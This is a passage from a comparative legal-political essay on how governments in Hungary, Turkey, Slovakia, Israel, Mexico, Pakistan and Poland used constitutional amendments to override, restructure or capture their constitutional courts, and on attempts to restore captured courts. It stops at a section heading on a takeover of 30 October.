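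Two days before the Fundamental Law took effect, parliament passed a separate document, the Transitional Provisions, and gave it constitutional rank. Together with the new constitution and statutes on the courts, it lowered the retirement age of ordinary judges from 70 to 62. Halmai reports that this removed 274 judges, including four of the five presidents of the appeal courts and about a quarter of the Supreme Court. The Constitutional Court annulled the statutory rules in July 2012, but by then the judges had lost their posts, and Hungary's president refused to withdraw the dismissals. In November the EU's Court of Justice found age discrimination. A 2013 law offered the judges reinstatement or compensation, but former court presidents could regain that position only if it was still vacant. Most of the judges took compensation.

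Parliament treated constitutional judges differently. In late 2013 it abolished the rule that they retire at 70, so the older judges whom the coalition had elected could serve their full twelve years. This makes it unlikely that the government wanted other judges to retire at 62 as a matter of principle.

The Transitional Provisions also ended the term of the Supreme Court's president, András Baka, three and a half years early. Baka had criticised the new retirement age and other judicial reforms, including in a speech to parliament in November 2011. Later that month deputies proposed ending his term. The Supreme Court was being renamed the Kúria, and a new law required its president to have five years' experience as a judge in Hungary, so Baka's seventeen years as a judge at the European Court of Human Rights did not count.

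Baka could not sue in Hungary, because the removal had constitutional rank. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled in Baka's favour on 23 June 2016, by fifteen votes to two on each of two points:

- Hungary had violated the right of access to a court. It could not justify barring Baka's claim by pointing to the same legislation that Baka was challenging.
- Hungary had violated freedom of expression. The order of events suggested that Baka had lost the post for criticising the government, and the government's explanation, that the court's functions had changed, did not convince the judges.

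Baka received €70,000 in damages but did not get the post back. The judgment still shows a limit on override by amendment, because a state cannot use a constitutional provision as a defence in Strasbourg, even though the provision binds national judges. The Strasbourg court had already held in 2013 that the 98 per cent tax violated a dismissed civil servant's right to property, which Hungary's own judges could no longer apply to tax laws.

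### The Transitional Provisions fall

The ombudsman asked the Constitutional Court to annul many of the Transitional Provisions because they were not transitional. In June 2012, Parliament tried to defeat the challenge by passing the First Amendment, which stated in the Fundamental Law that the Transitional Provisions were part of the constitution. In November, Parliament used the Transitional Provisions to introduce compulsory voter registration, which had nothing to do with the change of constitution.

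The ruling came on 28 December. In the Constitutional Court of Hungary's *Decision 45/2012. (XII. 29.) on the unconstitutionality and annulment of certain provisions* (2012), the majority reasoned in four steps:

1. The Fundamental Law authorised parliament to adopt transitional provisions separately.
2. Permanent rules exceeded that authorisation.
3. To become part of the constitution, permanent rules had to go through the amendment procedure and into the constitution's own text.
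4. The permanent rules in the document had done neither, so they were void.

Like Colombia's judges, the majority treated a question about content as one about authority, though the text of Hungary's constitution gave them better support. Germany's Article 79(1), which requires amendments to change the text expressly, serves a similar purpose. But a formal test can detect only formal faults, so the clause ending Baka's term survived because it was transitional by any definition.

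Five judges dissented, including four whom the coalition had elected in 2011. The majority also suggested that in a suitable case the court might examine whether the constitution respected the substantive values of a democratic state. This suggestion went further than the ruling of July 2011, and parliament acted before the judges had used it.

### The Fourth Amendment

On 11 March 2013 parliament passed the Fourth Amendment by 265 votes to 11, with 33 abstentions. It put most of the annulled Transitional Provisions into the constitution's main text, and with them rules that the court had rejected on their merits. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Provisions of the Fourth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary*, by a human rights organisation, matches several of them with the rulings they contradicted:

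| Subject | What the court had held | What the constitution now provided |
|---|---|---|
| Homelessness | Punishing people for living on the street violates human dignity (November 2012) | Parliament and local councils may ban living in certain public places |
| Family | The state must also protect families without marriage or children (December 2012) | Marriage and the parent–child relationship are the basis of the family |
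| Political advertising | Banning it in commercial media restricts election debate (January 2013) | Broadcast campaign advertisements may appear only on public channels |
| Churches | A vote in parliament on recognition invites political decisions (February 2013) | Parliament decides which churches to recognise |

Another provision let the state require graduates to work in Hungary for a time if it had funded their studies, a requirement the court had also rejected. Parliament did not include voter registration in the amendment. The government had dropped that plan after the court annulled the statute in January, so some rulings still changed policy.

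The amendment also altered the court's position:

- Article 24(5) confined the court to procedural review of amendments.
- The court's rulings from before 2012 lost their force as precedents, though not their legal effects. They included the 1990 ruling that abolished the death penalty, which stayed abolished.
- Tax and budget laws passed while state debt exceeded half of national income kept their partial immunity from review even if the debt later fell.
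- When an ordinary judge referred a law to the court, it had thirty days to decide.
- If a court judgment cost the state more than the budget could cover, the government could recover the money through a special tax.

The repeal of precedents did less damage than critics feared. By June 2013 the court was again citing its old rulings where the new constitution's wording resembled the old one's. The special tax would have made judges look responsible for the cost of the government's illegal acts.

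### The court accepts Article 24(5)

The ombudsman challenged the Fourth Amendment, arguing that provisions that contradict the rest of the constitution are formally invalid. The December ruling had encouraged that argument. In May 2013 the court rejected it, with four judges dissenting. The majority held that they could not extend their powers without express authorisation and that the constitution now settled the question. The one-sentence summary of the Constitutional Court of Hungary's *Decision 12/2013 on constitutionality of the Fourth Amendment of the Fundamental Law* (2013) mentions only an intention to keep interpreting the Fundamental Law as a coherent system.

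The Hungarian majority settled the question by applying a provision of the amendment under challenge. India's judges in 1980 and Poland's in 2016 refused to use a disputed rule to decide whether that same rule was valid. The Hungarian decision was not necessarily a sign of capture, since the court had taken a similar view of its jurisdiction for nearly twenty years. But the coalition had by then elected nine of the fifteen judges, and the majority retreated from a position the court had taken five months earlier.

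The Venice Commission objected that the Hungarian parliament was systematically using amendments to shield ordinary laws from review, which undermined the constitutional court and the separation of powers. It acknowledged that most European countries do not let courts review the content of amendments and that no common standard requires them to. The Commission's objection is sounder than one based on Article 24(5) alone, which would apply equally to France because courts there do not review the content of amendments either.

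International pressure had some effect. In September 2013, the Fifth Amendment removed the special tax and the power to transfer cases between courts, and relaxed the advertising rule, but it kept Article 24(5) and parliament's power to recognise churches.

### Two thirds as the constituent power

The government defended the Fourth Amendment as largely technical, because the court itself had said that permanent rules belong in the constitution's text. But the judges had told parliament only to consider which rules it still needed and at what level, not to put them all back. The Government of Hungary (2013) also denied overruling the court on the family, arguing that the new wording described the basis of family ties without excluding other families from protection. That is a fair reading of the text, but it hardly explains why parliament needed to add the wording so soon after the ruling.

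The broad defence was that a two-thirds majority of parliament is the constituent power and may write what it likes. Hungarian law gave this some support. Both the old constitution and the new one let two thirds of the deputies adopt an entire constitution as well as amend one, and the court's ruling of December 2012 called parliament the constituent power. The delegation argument is hard to apply when the body that amends the constitution may also adopt a new one. The government added that the constitution of 1989 was passed by the last communist parliament, which had not been freely elected. This leaves out the talks with the opposition that shaped the text, but a court defending it as an act of the people would have faced the same difficulty as a court in Chile.

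The defence is weaker as a claim about democracy, because the electoral system favoured the largest party and so spared the government the negotiation that a two-thirds rule is meant to force. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe replied that a two-thirds majority does not release a government from the duty to seek consensus. Even a true constituent power would have little reason to put rules on rough sleeping or student funding in a constitution, except to protect them from judges. Roznai's requirement of good faith is aimed at such amendments. Any opponent who wins two thirds can also rely on the government's theory, as the use of Article 24(5) after the April 2026 election illustrates.

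### Whether an eternity clause or a bolder court would have helped

In July 2011 the judges thought they had no text to apply against the amendment that removed their fiscal jurisdiction. An eternity clause protecting judicial independence would have given them one, and they might well have annulled the amendment. But Hungary had already tried a milder form of entrenchment, a rule added in 1995 that required four fifths of the deputies to approve the procedure for drafting a new constitution. The coalition repealed that rule by a two-thirds vote in July 2010 and then drafted its constitution alone, a textbook two-step amendment. It could have repealed an eternity clause in the same way unless the clause also barred its own repeal. Even then, it might have argued that a new constitution was not an amendment.

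If the judges had also annulled the enlargement of the court in 2011, the coalition would still have had its four extra seats by January 2012, because the Fundamental Law, which parliament had already passed, also provided for fifteen judges. To stop that, the court would have had to annul the new constitution. Its best argument would have been that the repeal of the four-fifths rule was void and so was everything that followed. Few courts have attempted anything comparable. Such a ruling would also have been the first that the government could not override by amendment, so nobody knows whether officials would have obeyed it.

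Keeping the court at eleven judges would have mattered more than blocking any single override. With the same vacancies, the coalition would have chosen five of the eleven by the time the court ruled on the Fourth Amendment in May 2013, one short of a majority. The packed court also helped the government after the coalition lost its two-thirds majority. In 2016 an amendment invoking Hungary's constitutional identity against EU migration policy fell two votes short, and Halmai recounts that the Constitutional Court then reached a similar result through interpretation.

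Requiring a second vote on constitutional amendments after an election would probably have done more than either an eternity clause or a bolder court. It would have delayed the nomination rule, the enlargement of the court, the new constitution and Article 24(5) until at least 2014, and until then every new constitutional judge would have needed opposition support. The coalition could still have passed all of these changes eventually. The requirement would not have stopped it from rewriting the electoral law, which took a two-thirds vote but no amendment, and in 2014 it won 45 per cent of the list vote and 133 of 199 seats, the minimum for a two-thirds majority.

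## Amendments that replace the judges or end their power of review

Hungary's court accepted in 2013 that an amendment could bar it from reviewing the content of amendments. Since 2008, governments in Turkey, Slovakia, Israel, Mexico and Pakistan have also used constitutional amendments to change who sits on their highest courts or what those courts may decide. In each country a majority of the judges had at some point claimed the power to review amendments. None of the five courts has yet stopped an amendment changing how its members are chosen.

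### Turkey

Turkey's constitution makes secularism unamendable but lets the Constitutional Court review amendments only for their form. On 5 June 2008 the court annulled the headscarf amendments by nine votes to two, citing Articles 2, 4 and 148 (reported in Bianet's *Constitutional Court Revokes The Headscarf Amendment*). The judges treated the content of the amendments as a matter of form:

1. Article 4 forbids anyone even to propose changing the republic's basic features, which include secularism.
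2. A proposal to change them is therefore invalid, however many deputies support it.
3. Whether a proposal is valid is a question of form, which Article 148 lets the court decide.

Colombia's judges used a similar argument, but the text better supports the Turkish one, because Article 4 does ban the proposal. The claim that headscarves on campus breach secularism is harder to follow. The amendments did not change the article on secularism, so the court had to hold that they changed the republic's basic features "indirectly", in the translation quoted by JURIST's *Turkish Constitutional Court publishes decision on headscarf ban* (2008).

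The governing party, the AKP, had a more urgent reason to fear the court. In March 2008 the chief prosecutor had asked the judges to dissolve the party and ban its leaders from politics, as JURIST's *Turkish court strikes down headscarf ban amendments* (2008) recounts. On 30 July six of the eleven judges voted for dissolution, one short of the seven required.

In 2010 parliament passed a package of amendments that gave the court seventeen judges in place of eleven full members and four substitutes. Parliament would choose three of them and the president the rest. The opposition challenged the package in court before the referendum. The judges again reviewed the content of the amendments and annulled a few phrases, some of them about how other courts nominate candidates, but left the enlargement in place. Voters approved the package on 12 September, with 58 per cent in favour.

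The enlargement did not give the government control at once. The substitutes became full members, so there were only two new seats to fill, and no sitting judge had to leave. In 2014 the enlarged court lifted a government ban on Twitter. It retreated most clearly after the failed coup of July 2016, when it stopped reviewing emergency decrees and dismissed two of its judges whom the police had arrested. The third of the four conditions, that judges be willing to apply the limit, thus failed about six years after the referendum. Ordinary vacancies and the arrests probably contributed as much as the extra seats, because an AKP president had been choosing most new judges since 2007.

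### Slovakia

Slovakia's constitution contains no unamendable provision. A 2014 amendment required both sitting judges and candidates to pass a vetting procedure based partly on information from the national security authority. The Constitutional Court suspended the rules for sitting judges, so for five years only candidates went through vetting, according to I-CONnect's *Slovak Constitutional Court Strikes Down a Constitutional Amendment*.

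On 30 January 2019 the court annulled the rules for sitting judges. It held that the constitution has an implicit "material core" and that the court may review amendments for violations of it. *Ghostwriters of the Slovak Constitution's Material Core* (2022) describes this as the first time a European court had established the doctrine without support in the constitution's text. The post also finds that much of the judgment resembles academic writing that the judges did not properly credit.

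Two weeks later, nine of the thirteen judges left because their terms had ended. Ľalík, in *The Slovak Constitutional Court on Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendment (PL. ÚS 21/2014)*, recalls that the media barely noticed the ruling because the fight over the judges' successors dominated the news. Officials accepted the ruling. The official text of the constitution, the National Council of the Slovak Republic's *Constitution of the Slovak Republic* (1992), even lists it alongside the acts of parliament that have changed the document.

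A new parliament, whose majority had promised to clean up the judiciary, responded in December 2020 with a constitutional law. The law introduced a retirement age for judges and checks on their assets. It also barred the Constitutional Court from reviewing constitutional laws, but did not change the court's membership. The second condition, jurisdiction, was no longer met once the law took effect in January 2021, 23 months after the ruling.

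The reformers had reason to worry, since the judges had annulled an earlier attempt to vet the judiciary. But the bar on review also protects amendments by later governments with other aims. In September 2025 Robert Fico, who was in opposition in 2020, got exactly the ninety votes needed for an amendment that recognises only two sexes and claims priority for national identity over EU law in cultural and ethical matters. Even if that amendment damages the material core, the court no longer has express authority to annul it.

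### Israel

Israel's Basic Laws serve as its constitution in place of a single document. The parliament, the Knesset, passes them and can amend most of them by a simple majority, so a governing coalition can write constitutional rules alone. In January 2023 the justice minister, Yariv Levin, announced a plan to weaken the courts, which included ending their power to annul Basic Laws. The first part to pass, that July, stopped judges from using extreme unreasonableness as a ground for annulling government decisions.

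All fifteen judges of Israel's Supreme Court heard the challenge to the amendment in *Movement for Quality Government in Israel v. The Knesset*, decided on 1 January 2024. Twelve held that the court could review Basic Laws, and eight voted to annul the amendment. No single theory of where the power of review comes from won a majority. The Israel Democracy Institute describes it as a power for exceptional and extreme cases in which the Knesset exceeds its authority.

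The eight-judge majority for annulment included two judges who had retired in October, one of them the court's president, Esther Hayut. They could take part only in judgments issued within three months of retiring. After that, the remaining thirteen judges would have upheld the amendment by seven votes to six. Two days after the ruling, the court also ruled that an amendment making it harder to declare a prime minister unfit for office would take effect only from the next Knesset. The postponement is close to the delaying role that Dixon and Landau recommend for judges.

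The coalition then turned to appointments. A nine-member committee selects Israel's judges. An amendment of March 2025 changed its membership and voting rules, starting with the next Knesset. The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset defends judicial appointments law in High Court filing* sets out the differences:

| Rule | Before | Under the 2025 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Seats for lawyers | Two, chosen by the bar association | Two, one chosen by the coalition and one by the opposition |
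| Votes needed for a Supreme Court judge | Seven of nine | Five, with support from both coalition and opposition |
| Consent of at least one Supreme Court judge | Needed in practice | Not needed |

All eleven sitting judges heard petitions against the amendment in June 2026. The court's president, Isaac Amit, warned that after fifteen years only judges chosen by politicians would remain on the bench, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court raises concerns over biased judges after committee overhaul*. Judge Alex Stein asked whether a district judge hoping for promotion would have to write rulings that politicians liked. The Knesset replied that even if the quality of appointees fell, lawmakers could accept that in exchange for greater public trust and diversity.

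This amendment is harder to call an attack on democracy than the 2023 plan, because a government could not fill the court alone. Germany also relies on agreement between parties, without giving judges a vote. But the amendment has a fallback for deadlocks, and Judge Yael Willner asked whether each side would wait for it to get its own candidate. As in India in 2015, the judges were also being asked to decide who should choose their successors.

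The fourth condition, obedience, has been the weakest in Israel. Levin refused to recognise Amit as president of the court and for about eighteen months did not convene the selection committee, which he chairs as minister. In May 2026 the Supreme Court ordered him to fill vacancies in the district courts. He called the order unlawful, but the committee met in June. The Jerusalem Post's *Seventy-nine judicial appointees to be sworn in after lengthy selection freeze* reports that four of the Supreme Court's fifteen seats were still empty in September. In *Israel's constitutional crisis deepens as 10 explosive petitions await High Court rulings*, Bandel (2026) reports that the government announced in July that it would not honour a ruling on the council that regulates commercial broadcasting.

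In October Levin promised to reshape the Supreme Court if the right won the election, but Benjamin Netanyahu's bloc took only 53 of the 120 seats. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's Knesset advances bills repealing Netanyahu's judicial overhaul laws*, the new majority has not formed a government because most of its party leaders refuse to govern with the Arab parties. It can still legislate, and a bill to repeal the 2025 amendment received 60 votes at its first reading on 30 November. The bill needs two more readings, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Bill to repeal Judicial Selection Committee changes passes first reading*. If it passes, the judges may never have to rule on the amendment, though any later coalition with a simple majority could bring it back.

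### Mexico

Mexico's Supreme Court had never annulled a constitutional amendment, but it had annulled ordinary laws that mattered to President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, including an electoral reform in 2023. In February 2024 López Obrador proposed an amendment to make every judge in the country stand for election. After the June 2024 elections the governing party, Morena, and its allies had two thirds of the lower house and were just short of that in the Senate, where an opposition member cast the deciding vote for the amendment.

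The amendment took effect in mid-September and the government's opponents lost within seven weeks:

1. Lower-court judges ordered officials to suspend the reform, but the Senate and the electoral authority went ahead. The new president, Claudia Sheinbaum, refused an order to remove the amendment from the official gazette.
2. On 31 October a second amendment barred all legal challenges to constitutional amendments, including those already before the courts.
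3. On 5 November the Supreme Court considered the reform anyway. Seven of its eleven judges supported annulling part of it, one fewer than the eight required.

Judge Juan Luis González Alcántara proposed a compromise to the court. Voters would still elect the Supreme Court and the electoral judges, but other judges would continue to get their posts on merit, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico to move forward with judicial elections after Supreme Court stalemate*. The seven judges who backed the proposal were therefore not trying to save their own seats.

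The required number of votes was in dispute. The reform cut the court from eleven judges to nine and lowered the majority for annulling a law from eight to six. Chief Justice Norma Piña tried to apply the lower number and failed. Dillon (2024), in *SCJN Closes Judicial Reform Debate in Morena's Favor*, notes that the court insisted on eight although the constitution's text now required only six. This created a puzzle like those that Alf Ross studied. If the reform was valid, the seven votes cast to annul it were enough, but if it was void, the old threshold of eight still applied and seven were too few.

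Expansión (2024) reported that four judges held that the court could not examine the reform at all. Three of them usually sided with the government, but the fourth, Alberto Pérez Dayán, had been expected to join the majority. He criticised the reform but argued that judges should not answer one folly with another by claiming a power they did not have. His view is respectable, since Mexico's constitution has no unamendable provision and the new text expressly barred the challenge, though opponents of the reform called him a traitor.

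One more vote against the reform might have changed little. Sheinbaum had argued that the court had no authority over the reform, according to Reuters' *Mexico Supreme Court fails to block some elements of judicial reform* (2024). Other leaders of her party had said they would ignore an annulment, according to The New York Times' *Mexico's Top Court Dismisses Proposal to Invalidate Judicial Overhaul* (2024).

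About 13 per cent of voters took part in the first judicial election, on 1 June 2025. Unofficial leaflets had told voters which candidates to choose, and all nine winners of Supreme Court seats appeared on them. Three of the nine were the sitting judges who usually sided with the government. The new court took office in September. Its best-known early rulings, that November, required companies belonging to Ricardo Salinas Pliego, a billionaire critic of the government, to pay large tax debts. These rulings are weak evidence of capture, because the companies had already lost in lower courts. A challenge to an amendment would not test the new judges' independence either, because even an independent court would have to explain why the October 2024 bar on such challenges did not apply.

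### Pakistan

Since 1985, Pakistan's constitution has barred courts from questioning an amendment on any ground. The wording is very close to that of the provision India's Supreme Court annulled in Minerva Mills. Pakistan's judges nevertheless held in 2015 that they could review amendments, though they upheld the ones being challenged. They had achieved more in 2010 by asking parliament to reconsider new rules on judicial appointments, which it changed within three months.

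The recent conflict began with an election dispute. On 12 July 2024 the Supreme Court awarded a share of the seats reserved for women and minorities to the PTI, the party of the imprisoned former prime minister Imran Khan. The ruling left the governing coalition without a two-thirds majority, and the Election Commission did not hand over the seats. That October the coalition found enough votes elsewhere to pass the 26th Amendment, which made two main changes:

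- A parliamentary committee would choose the chief justice from the three most senior judges. It passed over the most senior, Mansoor Ali Shah, who had written the ruling on the seats.
- A commission in which politicians had more influence would select the judges who heard constitutional cases.

In June 2025 judges selected under the earlier amendment reversed the ruling on the reserved seats and gave the seats to other parties, mostly in the coalition. In November the added seats helped the coalition pass the 27th Amendment, which created a Federal Constitutional Court above the Supreme Court.

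The new court took over constitutional disputes and fundamental rights cases, including those already pending, as Bar and Bench's *Why two judges of Pakistan's Supreme Court have resigned in protest* explains. Challenges to the amendments therefore went to a court that one of them had created. The president chose its first judges from among serving judges on the prime minister's advice, and The Wire notes that the amendment set no criteria for the choice. They retire at 68, three years later than Supreme Court judges, which gives an ambitious judge a reason to want the transfer.

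Shah and another judge from the 2024 majority, Athar Minallah, resigned on 13 November, the day the amendment became law. In his resignation letter, Shah called the amendment a serious attack on the constitution and said it had fragmented the Supreme Court (Malik, 2025, *Supreme Court judges Mansoor Ali Shah, Athar Minallah resign*). The resignations drew attention to the amendment but removed two of the judges most likely to resist the government in the cases left to the Supreme Court.

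In August 2026 the Supreme Court refused to accept a petition against the 27th Amendment, the Urdu-language outlet Express News (2026) reported. The new Federal Constitutional Court decided 8,735 cases in its first year, by the official count in Radio Pakistan's *Federal Constitutional Court completes first year, decides 8,735 cases* (2026), though a large caseload is little evidence of independence. The new court has also held that the Supreme Court's judgments are only persuasive and do not bind it, according to Malik's *FCC reasserts its status as apex court* (2026). It can therefore presumably disregard the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on reviewing amendments.

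Bilawal Bhutto Zardari, whose Pakistan Peoples Party helped write the 27th Amendment, complained in November 2026 that it had passed by "brute majority". According to Malik (2026), in *Bilawal's speech raises more questions about FCC*, he also questioned whether a court can work if only the government trusts it. A lawyer quoted in the article replied that the party should give up the reserved seats it gained from the reversal.

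### Which condition failed first

| Country | Conditions that failed, in order | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Willing judges | About six years from the 2010 referendum |
| Slovakia | Jurisdiction | 23 months from the 2019 ruling |
| Israel | Obedience, in part | From about a year after the 2024 ruling |
| Mexico | Obedience, jurisdiction, then enough willing judges | Seven weeks from the 2024 amendment |
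| Pakistan | Obedience, willing judges, then jurisdiction | Sixteen months from the ruling on seats |

Officials can obey a court only after it has ruled, so obedience logically comes last. But in Israel, Mexico and Pakistan, as in Poland, officials were already ignoring rulings while the old judges were still in office.

The size of the required majority does not explain the differences in speed. Israel's coalition could amend most Basic Laws with 61 of 120 votes and Mexico's ruling party needed two thirds, yet Israel's court has kept its powers for longer than Mexico's did. Israel's government faced mass protests and depended on small parties. Its 2025 amendment would also apply only after an election, which the coalition lost. Mexico's government had just won by a landslide and could finish amending the constitution before voters had another chance to judge it.

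### Whether annulling an amendment provokes retaliation

If annulling an amendment provokes the government to retaliate against the court, a cautious judge might uphold a bad amendment to protect the court for later cases. The best evidence of such retaliation comes from Slovakia, where parliament removed precisely the power that the judges had claimed. In Turkey, supporters of the headscarf amendments also responded to the court's ruling by demanding changes to the court. *The Turkish Constitutional Court and Civil Liberties*, published by the Ankara think tank SETA, urged parliament to alter the court's powers and membership. But the court itself had proposed in 2004 that it be enlarged to seventeen judges, and the attempt to dissolve the AKP gave the party a stronger motive to change the court than the headscarf ruling did.

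In the other three countries, the attack on the court began before it had annulled any amendment. Israel's government announced its plan a year before the court first annulled a Basic Law. The courts in Mexico and Pakistan had never annulled an amendment, and their rulings on elections and ordinary laws were enough to make them targets. El Salvador's new assembly dismissed its constitutional judges on its first day, before they could rule on anything it had done. Hungary's judges declined in 2011 to review the content of amendments, but parliament still adopted Article 24(5) two years later. A court can therefore be attacked without having annulled an amendment, although annulling one may bring an attack forward or influence its form.

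These cases cannot show how often annulling an amendment leads to retaliation, because they are famous because of the conflicts that followed. Suppose governments attack ten of every 100 courts that annul an amendment and ten of every 100 that uphold one. Annulment then makes no difference to the risk, but someone who has heard only of the ten courts attacked after an annulment will think annulment is very dangerous.

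Cases where governments accepted the court's ruling are easy to overlook. In September 2009 the Czech Constitutional Court annulled a constitutional law that cut short parliament's term, cancelling an election only weeks away. Politicians complained and amended the constitution to allow early elections in future, but they left the court alone. India's government obeyed the 2015 ruling on judicial appointments, and Colombia's president gave up seeking a third term in 2010.

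Selection can also hide the effect of threats. If judges uphold an amendment because they fear for their court, the government has no need to attack it, and the case looks like ordinary judicial restraint. A government with a large majority is more likely to pass amendments that judges annul, and more likely to have the votes to punish those judges. Annulment and punishment would therefore often occur together even if neither caused the other.

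A better study could start from a list such as Hein's 153 European decisions, compare amendments that courts narrowly annulled with ones they narrowly upheld, and follow each court for several years. It would have to account for the government's majority and any plans the government had announced before the ruling. It would still miss amendments that politicians dropped because they expected to lose in court, and amendments that opponents didn't challenge because they expected the judges to give in.

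## Restoring a captured court

A government that defeats the party responsible for capturing a court inherits the judges that party chose. Repairing the court then involves a dilemma:

1. A captured court rules on whether changes to its own membership are lawful, so its judges can protect their seats.
2. The new government can remove them lawfully only if the court permits it or if the government has the votes to amend the constitution.
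3. Without those votes, it has to defy the court or break the rules, as its predecessor did.
4. With them, it can write the judges out of the constitution, but Fidesz used its majority in the same way.

The second step does not account for vacancies. Polish constitutional judges serve nine years, and by September 2026 ordinary turnover had allowed a new parliamentary majority to elect eight judges to the fifteen-member tribunal. Waiting for vacancies is harder where terms are longer. A Hungarian judge elected in 2025 for twelve years could have stayed until 2037.

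### Hungary's two-thirds majority

On 12 April 2026 Tisza, a new centre-right party led by Péter Magyar, ended sixteen years of Fidesz rule. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, points out that 54 per cent of the vote gave Tisza 70 per cent of the seats. In 2022 the same share of the vote had given Fidesz 68 per cent of the seats. Tisza could therefore amend the constitution alone, as Fidesz had.

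Its first amendment, in June, limited prime ministers to eight years in office and counted past service, which keeps Viktor Orbán from returning. The 17th Amendment followed on 13 July, by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz boycotted the session, as ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026) reported. According to Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary’s Constitution to dismantle Fidesz’s grip on power*, its main provisions did the following:

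- They ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024.
- They restored a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which removed four of the fifteen, including the court's president.
- They cut constitutional judges' terms from twelve years to nine and let the judges choose their own president again.
- They returned the court's full power to review tax and budget laws.
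- They barred anyone who has served twelve years in parliament from standing again.

The retirement age and the return of fiscal review both reverse changes Fidesz made, and fiscal review exposes Tisza's own budgets to challenge.

The president mattered because he could veto bills or send them to the Constitutional Court. The ordinary way to remove him was impeachment, which requires an intentional breach of the law and leaves the decision to the Constitutional Court. Sulyok had led that court for eight years, as Daily Maverick's *Hungary rights groups criticise legislation to oust president* (2026) notes. In June he asked the court whether an amendment could end an official's term early. Seven judges withdrew from the case, and the court's president took it off the agenda, according to Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026). Sulyok signed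 the amendment under protest on 19 July.

### Fidesz meets its own rule

Fidesz asked the court to annul President Sulyok's removal, the retirement age and the limit on parliamentary service. On 17 August the judges refused, citing Article 24(5), which Fidesz had put into the constitution in 2013. Zoltai (2026), in *Mindegyik Fidesz-beadványt elutasította az Alkotmánybíróság, Baka András elfoglalhatja Magyarország köztársasági elnöki székét*, explains that the judges could check only formalities, such as the two-thirds vote and the required signatures. The majority added that the constitution has no eternity clause by which to judge an amendment's content. Five judges dissented in the case about Sulyok, including the court's president, Péter Polt, whose term the amendment was about to end.

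Fidesz had argued that an election majority does not embody the people's timeless will, and may not equate its programme with their unlimited constituent power. Windisch and Haszán (2026), in *Minden fideszes beadványt elkaszált az Alkotmánybíróság*, note the irony that Fidesz had rewritten every rule with its own two-thirds majority. The argument is still good, and close to Roznai's, but Fidesz had made sure that no Hungarian court could apply it. Fidesz argued less convincingly that András Baka, the Supreme Court president, had lost his post through a reorganisation, whereas the new amendment targeted one person. The European Court of Human Rights had rejected that account of Baka's removal in 2016.

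Every judge on the court had joined it under a Fidesz government, so the ruling could be taken as proof of independence. It could also reflect consistency with the position the court had taken in 2011 and 2013, or caution about ruling against the party now in power.

The ruling cleared the way for Baka to take over as president, as reported in the headline of Zoltai's article. He stood to gain the post through a constitutional provision, and had previously lost a different office because of one.

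### Objections from Tisza's sympathisers

Many of the amendment's critics wanted Fidesz's system dismantled. Amnesty International Hungary thought Sulyok unworthy of the office but still objected to how the government was removing him. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) found that the plans to remove the president and the head of the court lacked due process safeguards. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee complained that the public had only five days to comment, although the law requires at least eight. A broader objection is that any future government with two thirds of the seats could cite the precedent to dismiss whoever is in its way.

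The case for the removal rests on Sulyok's record. In 2025 he signed, without comment, an amendment that let ministers suspend the citizenship of some dual nationals and created a constitutional basis for banning Budapest Pride. Verfassungsblog's article concludes that he had lost the credibility to stand above party politics. It also argues that the clause did not target an individual, because Sulyok could be a candidate again. Although he was formally eligible, the deputies who had just voted to remove him would not have re-elected him.

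Tisza had campaigned on removing the president, and about 70 per cent of Hungarians supported removing him, but the twelve-year limit on deputies appeared without prior debate. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026) accept that President Sulyok's conduct could justify his removal. They object that the government's explanatory notes referred only vaguely to an "extraordinary authorisation by the voters" and did not explain what he had done or why milder options would fail.

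Sulyok also appealed to the Venice Commission, which first planned an urgent opinion and then postponed it to October. The Hungarian government added questions about making a new constitution, and the Commission now expects to adopt its opinion at its 11–12 December 2026 session, according to *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* (Sereg, 2026). By then Sulyok will have been out of office for months, so the opinion can influence only later decisions.

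Tisza describes the 17th Amendment as temporary, until Hungary has a new constitution. The party has promised broad consultation, a drafting process of a year or more under a parliamentary committee, and a referendum. Nothing obliges it to keep those promises, because two thirds of parliament can still adopt a constitution alone.

### Poland's president and the oath

Donald Tusk's coalition took office in Poland in December 2023 with a majority in the Sejm, but too few seats to amend the constitution or override a presidential veto. In March 2024 the Sejm resolved that the three people in the disputed seats were not judges and that the tribunal's president held the post unlawfully. The government stopped publishing the tribunal's rulings. Later that year the Sejm passed new laws on the tribunal. President Duda sent them to the tribunal instead of signing them, and they never took effect.

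The coalition also left seats on the tribunal vacant until March 2026, when the Sejm elected six judges at once. Duda's successor, Karol Nawrocki, swore in two of them. His office said that only two seats had fallen vacant during his presidency, and that the other four judges had taken part in public activity he disapproved of, according to XYZ's *Dispute over the Constitutional Tribunal. Testing the boundaries*. Many lawyers replied that the Sejm had chosen all six in the same way, so he could not accept some and refuse the rest. Law and Justice suspended one of its deputies for agreeing with the lawyers, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court rejects four new judges amid standoff* (2026).

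On 9 April the four took their oaths before a notary in the Sejm, but the tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, a former prosecutor close to Law and Justice, turned them away. In May the tribunal ruled that Poland's president has no duty to swear in the judges parliament elects, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court endorses president's right not to swear in new judges* (2026). In December 2015, before its capture, the tribunal had ruled that the president did have this duty. I-CONnect's *The Decision of the Polish Constitutional Tribunal* shows that Law and Justice deputies asked for the new ruling in early February, weeks before the Sejm elected anyone.

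By September the Sejm had elected eight judges, and Nawrocki had refused five of them. One was Maciej Berek, a former minister and close ally of Tusk.

### The takeover of 30 October

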